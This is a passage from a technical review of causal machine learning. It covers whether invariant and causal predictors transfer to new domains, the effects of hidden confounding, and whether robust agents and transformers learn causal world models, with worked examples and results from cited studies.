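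Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, considers what an analyst can do with data from only one environment. Confounding from many random sources distorts regression coefficients much as noise in a small sample does, so ridge and lasso regression, which shrink the coefficients towards zero, can reduce the distortion even with unlimited data. Cross-validation can't show how much to shrink them because the held-out data contain the same confounding. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the pattern of the coefficients. He asks readers not to quote this result without its strong assumptions, and the result would be a poor reason to interpret ridge coefficients as causal effects.

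### Which relation should stay the same

IRM learns features for which the best rule for predicting the outcome is the same in every environment. This is the wrong condition for the disease test described earlier, because the stable relation runs from the outcome to the feature.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three conditions, each suited to a different causal structure:

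- The features have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same outcome. This suits features that are effects of the outcome.
- The outcome has the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same features. This is close to IRM's condition.
- The features have the same overall distribution in every environment. This suits one kind of hidden confounding.

Enforcing the wrong condition can make the model discard information it needs. Behnam and Wang's method does not require knowing the structure in advance, though it still needs varied environments. It measures how badly the learned features violate each condition and gives the most weight to the condition the features can satisfy while still predicting well. Behnam and Wang prove that if the data follow one of the three structures and the environments differ in enough ways, the method identifies the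 right one. On the coloured digits, it also outperformed methods that enforce a fixed condition.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) shows that IRM's penalty is a squared form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. Lai and Wang replace the squared form with an absolute-value form that works for a wider class of losses and features.

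*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for models that are already trained. The test replaces one feature's values with values from a reference environment and measures how much the predictions change. It classifies the feature as causal if the average change is the same whichever environment the cases come from. The test needs at least three environments, and it misses different unreliable features than the older methods do. If an unreliable feature shifts by 1, −1 and 0 in three environments and the third is the reference, IRM and invariant causal prediction detect it but the new test doesn't. If the shifts are −1, 1 and 1, the new test can detect it but IRM doesn't.

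The test recovered six of eight causal features in bicycle-hire data. But it relies on the causes having the same distribution everywhere, so a hospital with older patients could make age look unreliable even if age is a cause. For linear models, the score depends only on how much each feature's distribution shifts, not on how heavily the model relies on that feature, so the method is better described as a test for unstable input distributions than for causes.

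### When the variables themselves are unknown

A photograph of a cow consists of pixels, but an analyst would draw a causal graph with the animal, the pasture and the light as variables. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "causal representation learning" for discovering such high-level variables from raw data.

Even a simple case shows why one environment isn't enough. Suppose that two independent Gaussian variables, Z₁ and Z₂, each with variance 1, determine the brightness of two pixels:

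- A = Z₁ + Z₂
- B = Z₁ − Z₂

In the data, A and B are also independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, so we can't tell from their distribution whether the underlying variables are Z₁ and Z₂ or A and B. Suppose that in a second environment the variance of Z₁ rises to 4. A and B become correlated, and the only two combinations that are uncorrelated with each other in both environments are A + B and A − B, which are 2Z₁ and 2Z₂. The second environment therefore identifies Z₁ and Z₂, apart from their scale and order, provided that they are independent and that the pixels combine them in the same way in both environments.

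Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result for predicting an outcome from hidden causes, which may depend on each other. The outcome is a linear function of hidden causes Z₁ plus noise, and the recorded inputs are a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden variables Z₂, which may be correlated with the noise. If a linear representation passes IRM's test in all the training environments, then it also passes in every other environment of this kind. The conditions are:

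- The mixture is the same in every environment, and some linear formula could recover Z₁ from the inputs.
- The noise averages zero and is independent of Z₁.
- The environments differ enough from each other, and there are more than d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps.

The IRM theorem requires more than 7 environments for 10 inputs and 5 features, and more than 1,090 for 1,000 pixels and 10 features. It identifies a stable prediction, but not the individual hidden variables. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that IRM's objective doesn't determine how many features the representation keeps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee what training will return.

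For text, Veitch and colleagues don't need to find every variable. They choose one attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and use labels for it during training. When the outcome shapes the text, as a reviewer's star rating does, they compare reviews with the same rating and penalise differences in the model's outputs between genres. When the text influences the outcome, as with votes on whether a product review is helpful, the right penalty depends on why the attribute and the outcome are related. If a common cause links sentiment and votes, they penalise differences in the overall distribution of outputs between positive and negative reviews. A model that ignores the attribute would satisfy these penalties, but so can a model whose prediction still changes when someone edits the text.

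Even a predictor that relies on the right variables needs training data that covers the values those variables will take in new settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that an image classifier is optimal in a new setting if it relies only on the "core" factors that determine the label, minimises the training loss, and meets no core factors in the new setting that were absent from the training data. A model that recognises cows only by their shape can ignore a beach in the background, but the theorem doesn't cover a breed whose shape the model never saw in training.

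## Do causal predictors transfer better in practice?

The theoretical case for using only direct causes rests on worst-case changes to the inputs. People who adopt a predictor usually face milder changes, such as a new region or a later year. Causal predictors did worse under these milder changes in a large test on real data.

### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting who has diabetes or who is unemployed. Each dataset came divided into environments, which they call domains. In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups, so they train a model on some groups and test it on another.

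They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all of the above, along with features that may affect the outcome but could also be affected by it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. Obesity is an example, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
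- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, high cholesterol and strokes.

Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, 4 counted as causal, 17 as arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 as anti-causal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for distribution shift. They ran 50 tuning trials for each method and trained 42,000 models for the main results. They tuned and selected models using only data from the training domains, then measured accuracy on held-out cases from those domains and on cases from the new domain.

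In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with the causal features came last. Accuracy also fell significantly less between the old domain and the new one with all features in 7 tasks. It fell less with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

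The differences in accuracy were much larger in some tasks than in others. In the diabetes task, accuracy ranged only from about 87.2% to 87.8% in the training domain and from about 82.5% to 83.5% in the new one, even counting a model that gives everyone the same answer. In the income task, it ranged from roughly 70% to 80% in the training domain and from roughly 60% to 80% in the new one.

The most surprising result is that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features. Used alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

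Methods that look for stable relations didn't help. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), risk extrapolation and three related methods, and none of these five methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks on which Nastl and Hardt ran it.

They also checked whether the results depended on how they had sorted the features. The conclusion held when they moved single features in or out of the causal sets and when they tried 500 random subsets per task, with one exception. When the task was to predict whether students answer a question correctly, models did better in the new domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exception doesn't support the claim that causal predictors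 transfer better.

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They think ordinary tables of personal data rarely meet the theory's assumptions, such as having every direct cause in the data. They also think supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which causal methods perform better.

### An earlier result with images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion about images in 2020. They compared methods for handling new domains, including IRM and risk extrapolation, under the same realistic conditions, and none systematically beat ordinary training (ERM). Their benchmark, DomainBed, became the standard test.

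*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results on a common image collection, where the task is to recognise objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. ERM averaged 60.6% accuracy, risk extrapolation 59.5% and IRM 58.0%. Some methods beat ERM, but only by about two points, and none of these looks for causal relations. CORAL, for example, which makes the overall statistics of the learned features similar across domains, scored 62.4%.

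These image models are now old. Nastl and Hardt's study is a stronger test of the causal argument because it compares sets of features directly, whereas IRM could perform poorly simply because it failed to find the causes.

### How large a shift has to be

In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, the effect's noise had to become six times as large before the purely causal predictor was better. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through a similar case with two causes and two symptoms of a disease:

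- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, both causes and the first symptom, X₃, shift upwards by t, but the second symptom still follows Y as before. The best predictor from all four features in the training data is their sum divided by 3. A shift in the causes does no harm, because Y really does rise with them. The shift in X₃ adds t/3 to the prediction for no good reason, so the squared error grows by t²/9:

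| Shift t | All four features | Both causes and X₄ | Both causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Using all the features is better than using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4 standard deviations of the symptom's own noise. For a large shift, the best choice is the causes plus X₄, because X₄ is a symptom that stayed reliable.

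It is hard to know in advance which symptom will stay reliable. If the training data come from two populations that differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone, and its error in the new population grows without limit as t grows. IRM and risk extrapolation keep all four features, so their error grows too.

A few labelled cases from the new population can show whether to use all the features or only the stable ones. Kostin and colleagues designed a procedure that uses such cases to discard bad sets of features. In simulations, it kept all the features when the shift was small and only the stable ones when it was large. At medium shifts, four labelled cases were too few to tell the sets apart, and eight worked much better. They also prove that, for any method, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between two candidate predictors.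 Knowing which features might be stable therefore helps little when the candidates are nearly equal.

Tests with artificial shifts also favor ordinary training (ERM) when the shift is mild. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods clearly beat ERM only when the researchers had made a misleading correlation extreme and then reversed it. In that case ERM did worse than chance, and the special methods, though better, did far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

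Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why using all the features works. Suppose a new region has more old people and fewer graduates, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome. The best prediction for each person is then the same in both regions, so a model that has nearly learned it in one region will do well in the other. Even if the chances do change, the most accurate guess may not. If someone's chance of being unemployed falls from 90% to 60%, the best guess is still "unemployed".

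The argument assumes that the regions differ only in how common each combination of features is. If people with the same features have different outcome rates in different regions, the best guess can change. For example, someone who tests positive on the disease test described earlier is much less likely to have the disease where it is rare.

### Missing causes and shifting confounders

The guarantee for causal predictors also fails if some causes are missing, and in these tasks many probably were. Nastl and Hardt classified only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality data as causal. They chose cautiously and admit that they may have excluded real causes. Other causes were probably never recorded.

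A missing cause does more damage if it also affects the inputs and differs between environments. Suppose each unit of tutoring X raises a pupil's test score Y by 1, each unit of a city's poverty U lowers it by 2, and poorer cities provide more tutoring:

- X = U + d
- Y = X − 2U

Poverty (U) is the same for everyone in a city, and d varies between pupils with variance 1. The records cover equal numbers of pupils in three cities, with U equal to 0, 5 and 10, but they don't include poverty. Within each city, pupils with more tutoring score higher. Across the pooled records, however, the slope of score on tutoring is −0.89 because the cities with the most tutoring are the poorest, which is another example of Simpson's paradox.

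In a fourth city with U = 15, tutoring averages 15 and scores average −15. The pooled line predicts an average of −13.9, which is off by 1.1 points. A formula with the correct causal slope, fitted to the same three cities, is Y = X − 10. It predicts +5, which is off by 20 points. The pooled line does better because tutoring is a good indicator of poverty. A formula that also uses the city's average tutoring, Y = X − 2 × average, correctly predicts −15.

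Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (*When Shift Happens*, 2025) argue that this kind of hidden confounding explains Nastl and Hardt's results. They simulated an outcome that depends on X and a hidden confounder whose average differs widely between environments. A regression on X alone learned the wrong sign, and IRM, risk extrapolation and a third robust method behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, corrected the sign. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden confounder further reduced the error in new environments, even though the feature neither caused the outcome nor resulted from it.

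On this account, the extra features in real data help because they stand in for unrecorded causes. For instance, state policy may affect both household income and who gets food stamps, and features with no direct influence on who gets them may carry information about the policy.

Reddy and colleagues' measurements on real data are less convincing than their simulation. For eight of the benchmark datasets, they estimated how much information the environment carries about the features, about the outcome, and about each once the other is known. All four quantities were above zero, as a shifting hidden confounder would imply. But several separate changes could produce the same pattern, including a change in the mechanism for the outcome. The estimates also can't be right as they stand, because the environment can't carry more than 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome. For seven of the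 eight datasets, the estimates for the outcome, given the features, are between 1.88 and 2.13.

Their accuracy results support part of the story. With boosted trees, average accuracy was:

| Features | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features, some of which may be causes. For three of the five methods tested, including a plain neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better in new environments than the full set. These averages come from random settings, without the tuning that Nastl and Hardt did, so they are weak evidence against using all the features. But all five methods did worst with the strictly causal features. Missing causes could explain that result even without hidden confounding.

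Gene data show a clearer sign of confounding. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using measurements taken under ordinary conditions and after interventions on particular genes. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features, which they attribute to the many unobserved variables that affect several genes at once.

### What the benchmarks can show

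A test can favour causal predictors only if it includes a shift that makes the other features misleading. Most image benchmarks have no such shift. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, the coloured digits, was built around a misleading correlation. In a widely used collection of satellite images, the test images are a few years newer than the training images, but the correlations in the training data don't reverse. Two other popular datasets have misleading correlations, one between birds and their backgrounds and the other between hair colour and other attributes, but they have no new domain to test on.

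Averages can also hide the worst-case benefit that the theory predicts. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) introduces a causal method that was competitive with others on average across domains, but beat all of them in the worst domain. The paper, too, calls for more real datasets with worst-case shifts.

Nastl and Hardt mention two medical tasks in which earlier research suggests that causal methods would help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. In both, something disrupts the link between the records and the patients' condition. Patients with asthma, for example, may get such intensive care in hospital that asthma looks protective in the records, but they don't get that care at home.

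If realistic benchmarks contain few such shifts, the reason may be that few occur, in which case the benchmarks are a fair guide to ordinary use. Another possible reason is that researchers build benchmarks from data that are easy to collect, and data from a second state are easier to find than data that capture a change in hospital practice. The studies above can't distinguish between these explanations.

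### Causal guidance that keeps every feature

Causal methods do better in studies that use causal information as a guide and leave all the features available. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the *CAFÉ* cited earlier) describes a program that builds new features by combining existing ones. The program first estimates a causal graph from the data and sorts the features into direct causes of the outcome, indirect causes and the rest. It then searches for useful combinations, favoring those that involve causes.

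The causally guided program was evaluated on US census data, with one model trained on California and tested on Texas and Ohio, and another trained on 2014 and tested on 2018. The program kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of these three shifts, a similar program without causal guidance did worse than a model that used the original features unchanged. Under artificial shifts, the causally guided program lost a quarter to a third as much performance as its strongest rivals did.

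These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, because the program could still use the non-causal features. The results show that a search through thousands of combinations can pick up accidental patterns, and that favoring likely causes reduces that risk. The estimated graph needn't be correct for this to work, which matters because the method that produces it assumes linear effects and no hidden confounders.

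A second study by some of the same researchers, *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of choosing a fixed number of features. On all 12 datasets with artificial shifts, the study's new method did best and invariant causal prediction came second, ahead of six other methods. On the six classification datasets, invariant causal prediction beat the best of those other methods by only 0.006 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method's lead over invariant causal prediction was also mostly small, but on two datasets it was about 0.14.

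Every method in that comparison had to discard features, and none was compared with a model that kept them all. The results therefore support choosing stable features when measurements are expensive, but not discarding features that are already available.

### Economic models in new settings

Economists have tested a related belief, that models based on theory transfer to new settings better than flexible learners do. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses data from experiments in which people said what sure payment they would consider as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. The data came from 44 groups of subjects in 14 papers.

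They compared two economic models with two flexible learners, a random forest and kernel regression. Expected utility, the simpler economic model, has one adjustable parameter, for people's dislike of risk. Prospect theory has four, so it can also represent people who treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities.

When the training and test data came from the same group, both flexible learners beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

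Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided the resulting error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means the transferred model did as well as the best of these. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest matched prospect theory in the easiest cases but did far worse in the hardest. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

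The gap came from differences in the lotteries rather than in the people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. Suppose one group saw prizes of up to $50 and valued a 50% chance of $50 at $22. A random forest trained on this group averages the values in its training data, so it can't predict more than $50 for any lottery. In prospect theory, the value of a given chance of winning a single prize is proportional to the prize, so the fitted model predicts $220 for a 50% chance of $500.

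This result is evidence about extrapolation rather than causal features, because all the methods used the same three inputs (two prizes and a probability), which the experimenters had set. Theory helped by supplying the shape of the function where there were no data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, interprets the result similarly and adds that more work is needed to show how widely it applies.

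### Another population is not an intervention

None of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks tests what would happen if someone changed an input. They tested their models on new people whose features had arisen in the usual way. High blood pressure can help identify diabetes in a new group of patients because diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure there too. But lowering a patient's blood pressure wouldn't necessarily cure their diabetes, even though a model with all the features might predict a lower risk if a doctor typed in the lower reading.

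A causal effect found in one place may differ in another. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller school classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

Tests of transfer can't simply replace tests of policy. Andrews and colleagues' method assumes that the new setting is drawn from the same pool as the old ones, and they note that the periods before and after a policy change are unlikely to satisfy this. The method could still work with data from before and after many past policy changes, because an analyst could then measure how accurate earlier predictions of this kind were, but such data are rare. Liang cites one study closer to policy, by Gechter and co-authors in 2019, in which structural models gave better recommendations about cash payments to families in new places than flexible learners did.

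In the tutoring example, a formula can predict a new city's scores well and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. If the fourth city gives every pupil one more unit of tutoring, scores rise by 1. The pooled line, which predicted the city's average fairly well, predicts a fall of 0.89. The formula that got the average exactly right, Y = X − 2 × average, predicts a fall of 1, because it uses higher average tutoring as a proxy for more poverty. The formula Y = X − 10 predicts the effect of the extra tutoring exactly, although its predictions of the city's scores were off by 20 points.

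## Do agents and large models learn causal structure anyway?

The pooled line in the tutoring example misestimated the effect of tutoring because poorer cities provided more of it and the records left out poverty. A system that learns from its own actions can avoid this problem. If it observes its action and the full state, and no hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, the conditional and interventional distributions are the same, as Madapathi notes in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026). Ordinary prediction then gives the effects of actions.

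Suppose software sets the doses at the first hospital using only the recorded severity and a random number. Ordinary training on dose and severity then gives the drug's true effect, because nothing else affects the dose and the random number varies it among patients with the same severity.

Language models also get causal information from training text that describes experiments and their results. A model trained on accounts of sailors recovering from scurvy after someone gave them lemon juice can predict what lemon juice will do for other people with scurvy, without running an experiment itself. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns observational data, and a report of a trial contains the result of an intervention. But text also repeats false causal claims, and a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce those too.

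### What good decisions under every intervention imply

These are reasons why a model might learn causal structure. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give conditions under which it must. They consider an agent that sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision, and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected payoff and its own. They assume that:

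- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause, though the agent needn't observe them all.
- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff. This is normally true of forecasting and classification.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different values of the variables are.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- Its regret is at most δ under every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to 1, adding 3 or swapping yes and no.

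If δ is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything upstream of the payoff, including all its probabilities. If δ is small, they give an approximate version that may miss the weakest links, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Both results hold for almost all environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, so that no decision depends on it.

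Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out the best decision after any intervention, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is proportionately small.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition. An agent can keep its payoff high despite interference only if it accounts for how the direct causes of its payoff affect that payoff. If someone interferes further upstream, the agent must also account for the causes of those causes, and so on.

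### Working out the mechanism from bets

A two-variable example shows how decisions reveal a mechanism. Suppose half of all people walk regularly, and 80% of walkers and 40% of non-walkers are in a good mood, which makes 60% overall. Either walking improves mood or a good mood makes people walk, and the data fit both. An agent can accept or refuse a bet on a random person's mood, winning 1 if it is good and losing 1 if it is bad.

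Now someone gets everyone to walk. The probability p of a good mood rises to 0.8 if walking improves mood, and stays at 0.6 if mood makes people walk. A good agent accepts the bet in both cases, so this decision alone doesn't distinguish them. An observer can learn more from a mixture. With probability q everyone walks, and otherwise something puts everyone in a bad mood. The expected payoff from accepting is

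q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

The best agent therefore accepts the bet only if q is above 1/(2p), which is 0.625 if p is 0.8 and 0.833 if p is 0.6. The observer can calculate p by varying q and noting where the agent switches. The observer then repeats this with an intervention that stops everyone from walking, mixing in good moods instead if the agent refuses the bet. If p differs between the two interventions, walking affects mood. In Richens and Everitt's version, the payoff depends on both variables, so the same method also shows whether mood affects walking.

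Suppose the agent sometimes chooses wrongly, but never when the mistake would lower its expected payoff by more than 0.05. If p is 0.8, it might switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, and the observer would estimate p to be between 0.76 and 0.84. That is precise enough to tell 0.8 from 0.6, but not to detect an effect that raised p from 0.60 to 0.62.

The same example shows why robustness doesn't solve the identification problem. When q is 0.7, the best choice is to accept if walking improves mood and to refuse if mood makes people walk. The records don't show which is true, so no training method could reliably produce the robust agent from them alone. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help. For example, if mood makes people walk, an intervention that improves everyone's mood will also increase walking.

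### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and Everitt do not show that any particular trained model has the robustness they assume. The hospital predictor that used only the dose lacks it. Nastl and Hardt's models did well in new regions and groups, but the theorem requires much more, namely low regret under every intervention on every variable, so it doesn't imply that those models learned any causes. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would require only part of the causal model. They note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data can't identify it.

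Low regret and a causal model each imply the other, so an engineer who doubts that a system has learned the mechanisms has equal reason to doubt that it would act well under every intervention. The theorem is more useful when tests show that a system acts well under a wide range of interventions, because those results are also evidence that it has learned causal structure.

Here too, saying that the agent "learned" a causal model means only that its decisions contain the same information as the model. The agent may not store a graph or reason with one.

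Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove one of the main restrictions by proving a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. Their algorithm for recovering the causal model can also use causal knowledge the observer already has.

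### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face a wide range of goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach and observe, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

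Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the error at 101 steps is at most about 0.005, which is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and still model rare events poorly.

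The proof again relies on choices between two options. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. An observer could let the agent choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most k times in 100 presses or that it opens more than k times. A good agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities if it pursues only immediate results. However, their method of recovering the probabilities can work when the agent is worse than the theorem requires. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

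An agent with many goals needs less causal knowledge than one that faces many interventions. Suppose an agent checks a person's walking and mood once a day and knows how each of its actions changes the probabilities of both. It can plan for any goal without knowing whether walking affected mood during the day or mood affected walking. It would need to know which affected the other only if someone else interfered with one of them.

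### When nobody announces the change

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Gupta and Imas's transformer had a similar advantage, because it received the parameters of each simulated economy. In practice, an agent often has to find out from experience what has changed.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is about what an agent must keep in memory to do well in more than one environment. Suppose two environments look identical at a junction, but the best action is to go left in one and right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. Suppose also that it always reaches the junction, the correct choice is worth 10 points more than the wrong one, and the agent loses at most 1 point on average in each environment. Ignoring discounting of later rewards,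 it then chooses wrongly at most 10% of the time, so someone who could read its memory could tell the two environments apart at least 90% of the time.

The agent only has to remember which environment it is in to pass this test. For an observer to recover the effects of actions from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues also require the memory to contain enough information to estimate how well each action would do on a range of extra goals that test what happens one step ahead.

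Transformers can learn to detect such changes. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers sequences of 30 examples in which the relation between input and output changed partway through. When the change came after the 12th example, errors jumped and then fell as new examples arrived. Transformers given only the range in which the change could occur did almost as well as a Bayesian method that weighs every possible time of the change.

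The transformers could adapt only after seeing examples of the new relation, whereas a structural model needs none if someone knows which equation changed and how. Quick adaptation may be enough for a forecaster who can tolerate a few errors, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to make the change.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Astronomy offers a good test of whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the mechanism. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance on solar systems outside its training data.

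They then trained the model further on small datasets whose outputs depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A model that already organised orbits by these quantities should extrapolate well from a few examples, but the transformer did not. It often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They used a search program to find the formula that best matched the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law from that model's predictions every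 time.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the transformer could not have worked out from the positions. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But the missing mass doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models to predict the next move, then trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. To predict moves, the models had needed to learn only enough about the board to tell which moves were legal.

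Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit result to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training without information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its internal map of positions was too distorted to give the accurate distances that the force law requires.

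Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits and gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and measured how well a linear formula could read different quantities from the network's internal activity (an R² of 1 is perfect):

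| Positions the model sees | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network mainly represented the force with two positions and the ellipse with 100. It predicted better with 100, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate model on these orbits would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less well.

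Suppose a rocket then pushed the planet into a new orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix positions from before and after the push. A model that calculates the force from the last two positions could be right again as soon as both came after the push. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to do better in unfamiliar situations, but did not test this.

They set the limit at two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. Researchers studying an unknown system wouldn't know where to set it. The results therefore show that a transformer can represent the mechanism if the training setup favours it, and that training only for better prediction may favour something other than the mechanism.

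### Models that predict the effects of actions

The orbit models learned only from observation, but Madapathi tested models that learn from interventions. The simulated systems had 10 or 20 variables, each of which depended on the previous values of a few others. In about half of the training steps, an intervention set one variable to a random value. A planner then used each model to choose among six actions. It simulated three steps ahead for each action, rejected any that looked unsafe, and did nothing if none remained.

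One model had a separate small network for each variable and learned which variables affected which. An action replaced the mechanism of the variable it set and left the others alone. The three rival models, including a small transformer, had no such structure. The table shows how often the planner chose unsafe actions, on a scale where 0 is the result with the true equations and 1 is the result of assuming that actions have no effect:

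| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms for the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Separate mechanisms for learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The structured model in the first row had a lower three-step prediction error than the unstructured ones in all 396 paired comparisons. On the 10-variable systems, it also recovered the true causal graph in every run. Its advantage in safety was less consistent. With 10 variables and one set, it was safer than the best competing model in only 8 of 15 pairs, which could be due to chance.

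Its advantage was clearer on the smaller systems when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. This would be expected from autonomous relations, because a model that has learned each mechanism separately can combine two interventions it has only seen one at a time.

The unstructured models still did far better than a planner that ignored the effects of actions. With 10 variables, one of them set by the action, the best model removed about 70% of the avoidable unsafe choices. The models had learned from randomly chosen actions with an almost complete view of the state, and under those conditions ordinary prediction should give causal effects. For the figures in the table, Madapathi also overwrote the variable that each action set with its new value, so the models only had to predict what would follow.

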